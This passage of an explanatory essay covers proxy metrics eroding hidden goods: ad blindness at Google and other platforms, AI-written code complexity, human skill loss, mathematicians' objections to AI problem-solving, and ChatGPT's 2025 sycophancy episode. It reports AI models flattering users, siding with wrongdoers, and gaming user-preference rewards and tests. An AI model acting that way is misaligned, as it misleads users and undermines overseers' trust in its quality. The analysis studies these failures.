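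Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described this reasonably well, with the same learning rate *k* for all ten:

learned change after *t* days = final change × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

If *k* were 0.02 per day, users would have done about 45% of their learning after 30 days and 83% after 90. A drop of 2.5% after 90 days would then imply a final drop of about 3%. So engineers who know *k* can estimate the final effect without waiting for it. On this curve, a constant supply of poor ads lowers users' willingness to click until it levels off above zero, much as a moderate catch lowers the number of fish in a lake.

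Long experiments also have weaknesses. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser, but people delete them. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, also warns of survivorship bias. If a change drives people away, the experiment ends up measuring those who didn't mind it. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted the effects they measured, and there is no obvious reason why it should predict errors caused by cookies. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects. These findings are good evidence that the learning is real, but estimates of its size may still contain some error.

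### Building the long term into everyday tests

Google couldn't run a three-month study for every proposed change, so Hohnhold and colleagues used existing studies to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available within a short test. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) identifies two measures that matter, ad relevance and the quality of the pages the ads lead to.

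Each study supplied only one data point, so Google had very little data for building the model. Several studies also tested similar changes. If one of two near-identical studies is used to build the model and the other to check it, the model will look more accurate than it is. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore kept such studies together when checking predictions. They also preferred simple models that people could interpret. The predictions worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but changes to page design were much harder to model.

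Google then added the predictions to its overall evaluation criterion, the measure engineers use to decide whether a change is an improvement. In the example above, a criterion that included the predicted 5% loss of clicks would show a 1.8% fall in revenue during the first test instead of a 3.4% gain. Google has since looked for similar short-term stand-ins elsewhere. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) wanted to get users to return to a platform more often, but return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

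The advertising studies led Google to make two large changes. In 2011 it changed its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. Linden says Google makes more money in the long run this way. Hohnhold and O'Brien are more cautious about other websites, saying similar cuts would likely have a neutral or even positive effect on business.

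### The price of blindness inside the auction

Internal slides that Google had to disclose in the US government's antitrust case show how the auction uses this measure. It scores each ad by its long-term value:

long-term value = bid × predicted chance of a click − blindness cost

Suppose one advertiser bids $2 a click for an ad that 1% of users would click, and another bids $1.50 for an ad that 1.2% would click. Per thousand showings, the first ad is worth $20 and the second $18. If the blindness cost is $5 for the first and $1 for the second, the scores are $15 and $17, so the second ad wins. The support agent's score was similarly the number of tickets closed minus a charge for lost trust. The blindness cost works as a shadow price, though the slides don't use that term.

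Google also sets reserves, thresholds that keep poor ads lower on the page or off it. One set of changes, called Melting Pot, raised the reserves and greatly reduced the number of ads. Revenue per search fell sharply, then recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. People also seem to have learned to search about 0.4% more. A test lasting a week or two would have led Google to abandon the project. But higher reserves also raise what advertisers pay, so users' renewed attention to ads may not explain the whole recovery.

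*User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory behind such a score. In its model, each ad raises or lowers the user's willingness to click in the next round, and the auction maximises discounted revenue over all future rounds. The best auction adds a correction to each ad's immediate value for its effect on later clicks. The correction can be positive, so the auction may show a good ad that isn't worth showing for today's revenue alone, as an investment in the stock of users' willingness to click.

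### How far the pattern holds elsewhere

LinkedIn applied Google's method to its news feed and found a much weaker long-term effect. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads from three to nine, compared with the normal six. Over three months, members who saw more ads became less likely to click them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and more ads generally still meant more revenue. One possible reason is that LinkedIn kept ad quality constant, while Google's researchers attribute most ad blindness to poor quality. The experiment may also have been too short, because most of the long-term effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them.

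Pandora, a music streaming service, ran a much longer test, described in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Almost 35 million listeners were divided into groups that heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. By the end, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and a one-month test would have found only about a third of it. If search users learn as slowly as Pandora's listeners did, a three-month test would be too short, although Google's curves seem to level off sooner.

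Pandora's losses were still small compared with the increase in advertising. The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest, but in the final month it listened only about 4.5% less, so it heard roughly 75% more ads in total. More ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which covers a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, reports that the effect on subscriptions settled within six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore have missed part of the loss of listening.

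Ads don't always deplete anything. Goli and colleagues cite work by Sahni and Zhang, who found that people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, possibly because the ads contained useful information.

The longest comparison comes from Facebook, which since 2013 has kept ads out of the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. Companies use a holdout group like this to measure the slow effects of a change, by comparing people who get the change with people who don't. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues ran a survey in 2022 that offered 53,083 users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would be carried out. They used the share who refused each amount to estimate the median value that users placed on Facebook. It was $31.04 a month for people who saw ads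 and $31.95 for people who didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is evidence against the simple view that years of advertising wear down a service's value to its users. But a moderate loss is still possible, because the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. A loss of $3 would be about a tenth of Facebook's value to the typical user and almost as much as the $3.18 a month Facebook earned from the average user worldwide at the time. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

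People who saw ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had tired of it or the ads had sent them to other websites. The researchers also didn't measure ads blindness, which concerns how willing people are to click ads, not how much they value the service.

### Why this stock had a protector

Google protected its users' attention because losing it cost Google money. According to the slides, the company sets its reserves to maximise long-term revenue. The blindness cost therefore counts a bad experience only to the extent that it changes what people later click or search for. If users had disliked the poor ads but kept clicking out of habit, the measurements would have shown no loss, and Google would have had no financial reason to remove them.

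Pandora shows how incomplete this protection can be. When an annoyed listener pays to escape the ads, the annoyance increases revenue, so measuring it more accurately won't lead a company that cares only about revenue to reduce it. Goli and colleagues report that Pandora could raise its subscription profits, without losing advertising profits, by giving some listeners more ads and others fewer, though listeners might end up worse off. This protection is even less likely to extend to the wellbeing of people who talk to chatbots, since someone who becomes too dependent on a chatbot may use it more.

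## Software and mathematics: finished work counted, human understanding not

Google could estimate how far its users' attention to ads had worn down because it could count clicks. People's understanding of a computer program or a mathematical proof is harder to measure. In software and mathematics, AI now produces finished work faster than people can study it, and the stock at risk is their understanding of that work. Unlike the answers on question sites that AI models learn from, this understanding exists only in people's heads, so a team loses it when its experts leave.

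### Counting code

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published figures on its code output in November 2026, in an updated prospectus for its stock market listing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who could carefully read ten times as much code as they used to write would still get through less than a quarter of what they now contribute.

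These figures measure volume, but the condition of the code matters too. Messy code creates extra work later, which programmers call technical debt. A team may understand messy code well, but keeping up that understanding takes more work.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Most had adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by the configuration files that Cursor users often leave among the code. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that hadn't adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had been similarly active.

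They then subtracted the change in the other projects from the change over the same months in the projects that adopted Cursor. This isolates Cursor's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Nobody can check that directly, but He and colleagues found no significant sign that the groups were diverging before adoption.

| Measure | Average change due to Cursor |
|---|---|
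| Commits (saved batches of changes) per month | no significant change |
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% |
| Warnings from a program that looks for likely faults | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | no significant change |
| Complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow | +41.6% |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

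Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. Among projects growing in similar ways, those with Cursor had no more warnings than the rest, though their code was still about 9% more complex. He et al. suggest that models may write code that is hard to read because they are trained to prioritize passing tests over readability. If so, readability is an attribute that the proxy omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

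Complexity also slows later work. He and colleagues estimate that each 1% increase in complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 0.7%, so a 41.6% increase would reduce them by about 22%. But they also estimate that Cursor nearly triples the lines added when complexity stays the same, so even with that increase, a project would add about 2.2 times as many lines as it would without Cursor. Complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain. A manager who counts only lines would therefore see no reason to worry about complexity.

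He and colleagues think the extra speed disappeared because many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, the gain in speed persisted. The study's evidence that messy code wiped out the gain is therefore weaker than its evidence that Cursor made code harder to follow.

The tools in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and much better ones have since replaced them. Volunteers run many open-source projects, and companies may review code more strictly. He and colleagues also point out that complexity scores were meant for human-written code, so the scores may penalise patterns that a machine can check easily.

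### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Most coding benchmarks only check whether a program passes a set of tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what they can do.

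Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made it harder in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. The instructions are informal, so the agent has to work out some requirements. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, the agent should fix both. Graders also look for things that help the next programmer, such as reusing existing code and following the project's conventions.

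A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of the points. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. If the overall score is a simple average, Opus 5.5 met all the essential requirements in at least 45.5% of its attempts, because no solution can score more than 100%.

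Grok 4.7 was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version of the benchmark but 17 points behind on the new one, which has larger tasks and more requirements. Models that look similar on an easier test can therefore differ a lot in how much they leave for someone else to fix. But the benchmark's standard is stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference answer differs from the change the project accepted, partly because Cognition's reviewers often found problems in the original.

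Benchmarks like this show that designers can include part of a hidden stock in a score, and a developer could use similar criteria as a reward. But these criteria measure whether people could maintain the code, and code can meet all of them even if no one on the team has read it.

### What programmers learn when AI helps

Researchers have to test people to find out what they understand. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), in a review that treats skill as a stock, describes a 2026 trial in which Shen and Tamkin did this. They had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code, and randomly assigned who could use AI. The engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They also didn't finish significantly faster, so they learned less without any measurable gain in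 output.

Screen recordings showed that engineers who kept thinking about the problem while using AI tended to learn, while those who handed the work over tended not to. But the engineers chose how to use it. Handing the work over may have prevented learning, or the people who did so may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

Other trials disagree about the average effect. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, which raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, help from AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard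 deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

The same assistant can build up skill or hold it back, and a count of finished tasks doesn't show which it has done. If the reward is the number of tasks finished, handing over the answer will usually earn more than explaining it. A trial that randomly assigned people to get either hints only or full solutions would show more clearly how much this matters.

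A team's understanding can also shrink without anyone forgetting anything, if experienced people retire or change jobs and newcomers learn less than their predecessors knew. This loss takes years to build up, so a test one week later can't detect it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, mathematicians made the same complaint about solved problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

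The medallists argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. A person's solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can announce a solution and move on to the next problem, leaving no time to explain the method or credit earlier work. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground".

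This is a clear case of Goodhart's law. Solutions and understanding went together while people did the solving, but the link weakens when companies use AI to maximise the number of solutions. The idea that understanding is the goal predates the medallists' declaration. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had called for action on AI in mathematical research. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, who later signed the medallists' declaration, welcomed it and described human understanding as the goal of such research.

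The medallists are also worried about students, who often get problems from their advisers mainly to develop their skills. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, begins with an example of how much a failed attempt can teach. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by listing the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

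- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
- third differences: 6, 6

For cubes, the third differences are always 6, which is 1 × 2 × 3. Gowers discovered that the pattern continues for higher powers, so the fourth differences of fourth powers are always 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A count of solved problems would leave this work out. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) quotes Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, who worries that AI tempts students to skip such struggles. It readily gives them one answer, so they miss the other ways to reach it.

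The declaration is a warning from people who know the field well, and it contains no measurements of lost understanding. The loss it describes would be hard to see in its early years.

### Who chose the proxy?

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but finds the declaration unsatisfying. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Doğan writes that universities have always rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. Hiring committees look at publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. Doğan argues that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it.

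This seems right, and it explains why the problem has only now become urgent. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, maximising the proxy helped at first and did harm only when the agent pushed it further. Similarly, counting papers may have worked tolerably well when each one took a person months of thought. If so, even if AI companies stopped chasing famous problems, universities would still reward mathematicians for papers that AI can write.

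### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that it did so because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

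The cap limits a flow, the number of papers that reviewers have to read. ICLR, a machine learning conference, has a looser cap for 2027 of 20 papers per author, or one paper for people who have never published at a major AI conference. A cap doesn't show whether authors understand what they submit.

The video comes closer to testing human understanding. An author who can't follow the proof will find it hard to explain, and publishing the video under their name puts their reputation at risk. But an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote, and the video shows only what one author understood when it was recorded. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, though they would take much more of the reviewers' time. The rule also doesn't test whether anyone else in the field comes to understand the result, which is the medallists' larger concern.

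### Could machines keep the understanding?

AI can also help maintain the stock of human understanding. An AI agent that Cognition used to check its benchmark found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted, and human reviewers reported it to the maintainers. STOC 2026 offered authors an optional AI review of the rigour of their proofs. Participants in Contractor and Reyes' study learned more when they used AI for explanations.

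For code, He and colleagues propose assistants that write tests, recommend simplifications and make fewer suggestions once a project's complexity passes a healthy level. Limiting suggestions this way resembles a safe minimum standard for a species, because the agent has to slow down no matter how much more output it could add. The limit is only a proposal, and the study didn't test whether AI can reverse the complexity it adds.

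In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes the bolder argument that people may not need to understand as much. He says mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. Some proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and compares AI to satellite navigation, which made the skill of finding longitude unnecessary for most people. The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, makes a gentler comparison with library shelves, where readers used to find interesting books beside the one they had come for. Online search ended this, although people valued it.

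Nguyen's argument assumes that machines can replace some of what people used to know. This is most convincing when there is an independent check. A mathematician can safely build on a proof that nobody understands if a computer has verified every step. But verification doesn't identify the next question to ask, and the ability to form new questions is among the things the medallists want to protect. Satellite navigation still depends on engineers who understand it, so the comparison supports having fewer experts, but not having none.

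Checking everything that matters is harder in software, because users leave much of what they want unstated. FrontierCode tests whether models meet these unstated requirements, and the best models still lose more than half the points. While that is true, somebody has to understand the code well enough to notice what the agent missed. If models improve, that person may need to know less about individual lines and more about what the whole system should do.

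Anthropic plans to preserve some human understanding despite its very large output of code. Europa Press reports that the company says in its prospectus that it doesn't expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build new generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge of that work. It also warns that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so it may not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it has happened. By then, its staff could already be well behind in understanding what Claude has built.

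## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: approval rose and honesty fell

A chatbot company can easily count how many users like an answer, but judging whether the answer was honest is much harder. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was so sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them against their interests. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

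### Release and rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. They also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update, then ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure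 of success at OpenAI.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and gave excessive praise. OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy that could have supported this impression, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose the A/B results over its testers' impressions.

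OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained almost immediately. When one of them jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

The previous version, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates both had the problem. OpenAI didn't go back to a version before GG because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people a day kept using a model the company knew was too flattering.

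### How a new reward weakened an old one

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened the influence of its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a signal can do this without making the primary signal any less accurate. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest reply scores 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one scores 6 + 3*w*.

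| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above a third. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.1, either change is harmless alone, but together they make the flattering reply score higher. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment was similar in that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the combination may have made the model more flattering. The restaurant agent in Cross and colleagues' example also failed because of wrong weights.

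*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reprints a Wall Street Journal story, describes another way that user approval entered the training besides thumbs ratings. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained its models on their choices, a method known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method hardly improved in internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. Some employees warned that overusing these choices could make a model unsafe, but the gain in daily users was large, and engineers kept using them for later updates.

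This is stronger evidence than the April episode that approval can rise without answers improving. But science and reasoning tests don't measure everything that makes an answer good, and some of the extra votes might be deserved, for clearer explanations or a friendlier tone.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested how such answers affect the people who receive them. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now old. The version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, so the April update can't have caused its sycophancy.

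The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who left their rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

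The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, some of which involved deception or breaking the law. On ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, or a rate of roughly 86%, because Cheng and colleagues chart it as a difference from the human rate. These percentages exclude replies that took no explicit side. On the ordinary requests, the typical model took a side in only 885 of about 3,000 replies, so 86% overstates how often users would see explicit endorsement. When the researchers tried different ways of counting the replies that took no side, the models still endorsed actions far more often than people did.

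Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Each read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit community that they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

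| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair the conflict, such as by apologising | −28% | −10% |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

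The live chat is more realistic, and its effects on repair and belief were much smaller. The 10% drop was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a journal version in *Science* the following March, adding a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people. The new experiment repeated the imagined disputes but told some participants that a person had written the reply. Sycophantic replies cut participants' willingness to repair the conflict by 21% and raised their ratings of the reply's quality by 15%. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The journal version also reports on messages that participants had to write to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. These messages are closer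 to real behaviour than ratings on a scale, although nobody sent them.

The experiment's main weakness is that neither group got a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, so they compared praise only with criticism. Part of the 28% may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the live chat, the critical model also found fault with everyone, even people who had done nothing wrong. The experiment shows that the model's stance changed people's minds, but not that the sycophantic advice was worse in each case. The imagined disputes are better evidence for that, because the Reddit community had already judged the person in them to be at fault.

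### Trust can rise as advice gets worse

In the ticket example, a survey would have revealed that customers lost trust when the support agent rushed, but a survey after Cheng and colleagues' experiments would have recorded a gain. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more than the critical one and called it "objective" and "fair" about as often.

More trust also increases the damage that bad advice does. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, 10 of them bad, and users follow half, including 5 of the bad ones. If sycophancy raises the number of bad pieces to 30 and trust raises the share followed to 55%, users act on 16.5 bad pieces. A company that rewards its chatbot for trust would count the 5-point increase in advice followed as an improvement.

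The stock to protect is therefore users' justified trust in the advice. Measuring it requires a standard other than the user's opinion, such as the Reddit community's judgement or how the dispute turned out a month later. Users may never discover for themselves that their trust was misplaced. People who click a poor ad soon find out that it was poor, so Google's long-term tests could detect what they had learned. But someone who doesn't apologise to a friend because of a chatbot's advice may lose the friend without ever connecting the two.

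### The study of heavy users

OpenAI had evidence about a related risk a month before the April release. It had worked with MIT researchers on a study that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that people who used it longest each day were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more likely to use it compulsively.

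Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. But participants decided how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. Something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both.

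Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this doubt. The adjustment doesn't account for someone whose life got worse in the second week. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so that measurement may already have included part of the effect. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

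Random assignment to voice or text affected how long people talked, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text. At the same level of use, the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. The assignment can't isolate the effect of time, because voice also changed what people talked about. A trial that randomly capped some people's daily use would come much closer to doing so.

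People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it. Again, the study can't show which came first, but the link is another reason not to treat rising trust as a sign that all is well. OpenAI later acknowledged that, as of April, its research on emotional reliance hadn't become part of how it approved new versions.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. The last column applies those estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then.

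| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that small errors matter a lot when a problem is this rare. Among a million users, a rate of 0.07% means 700 people. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.03% of users without symptoms, about 300 of those 700 would have been flagged by mistake. The detector also misses some people who are in distress.

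The estimates don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, but these cases don't show how often the chatbot was the cause. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review of delusions linked to AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company that rewards long conversations could end up rewarding ones in which the chatbot endorses delusions.

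OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, cut the rate of unsuitable replies by about 80% in conversations that suggested emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations of this kind found a 42% drop, but they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour and ran the tests itself, so an outside assessor's figures would be more convincing.

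### OpenAI's case for return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it doesn't measure success by clicks or time spent. It said it cares more about whether people do what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It does track whether people return each day, week or month, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI argued that its interests match its users', since people who get real help will keep subscribing.

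This argument is reasonable because a user gives a thumbs-up within seconds but decides whether to return after having time to try the advice. Someone whose code failed or whose letter went badly has a reason to go elsewhere. For tasks like these, return visits should be a better measure than immediate ratings.

But return visits failed as a signal when OpenAI needed them. Users came back more often to HH, the version that the company had to withdraw, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic model. People return for help, but also for praise or out of dependence, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

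After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people tire of flattery. But if they come to depend on it, measuring satisfaction over a longer period makes the problem worse, as it did when a curt answer led the customer to file a second ticket. OpenAI also wants people to leave having done what they came for. That aim avoids this problem but is harder to measure. Someone who came for reassurance after a quarrel and got it would also say the visit had succeeded.

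### Growth targets after the rollback

OpenAI changed its procedures, promising to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. No amount of approval can make up for failing such a condition, whereas it could outweigh a penalty in the reward. The condition is therefore closer to strong sustainability than to genuine savings, which lets gains in one stock offset losses in another.

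In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. In December, according to the Journal story that Low reprints, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. OpenAI said in the same story that it balances such feedback with expert review and had adjusted its training so that the feedback wouldn't become too powerful.

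OpenAI has also pledged not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that the pledge will be hard for outsiders to check and hard for OpenAI to keep, since even a small rise in engagement can bring in much more advertising money. But OpenAI can keep the pledge and still have a target for daily users, because someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute every day counts as much as someone who uses it for hours.

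ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Information reported in July 2026 that the total was close to a billion. Reducing sycophancy may have slowed OpenAI's growth, but we can't tell from these figures by how much, because Google's chatbot was improving quickly over the same months.

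### Retiring GPT-4o, and later tests

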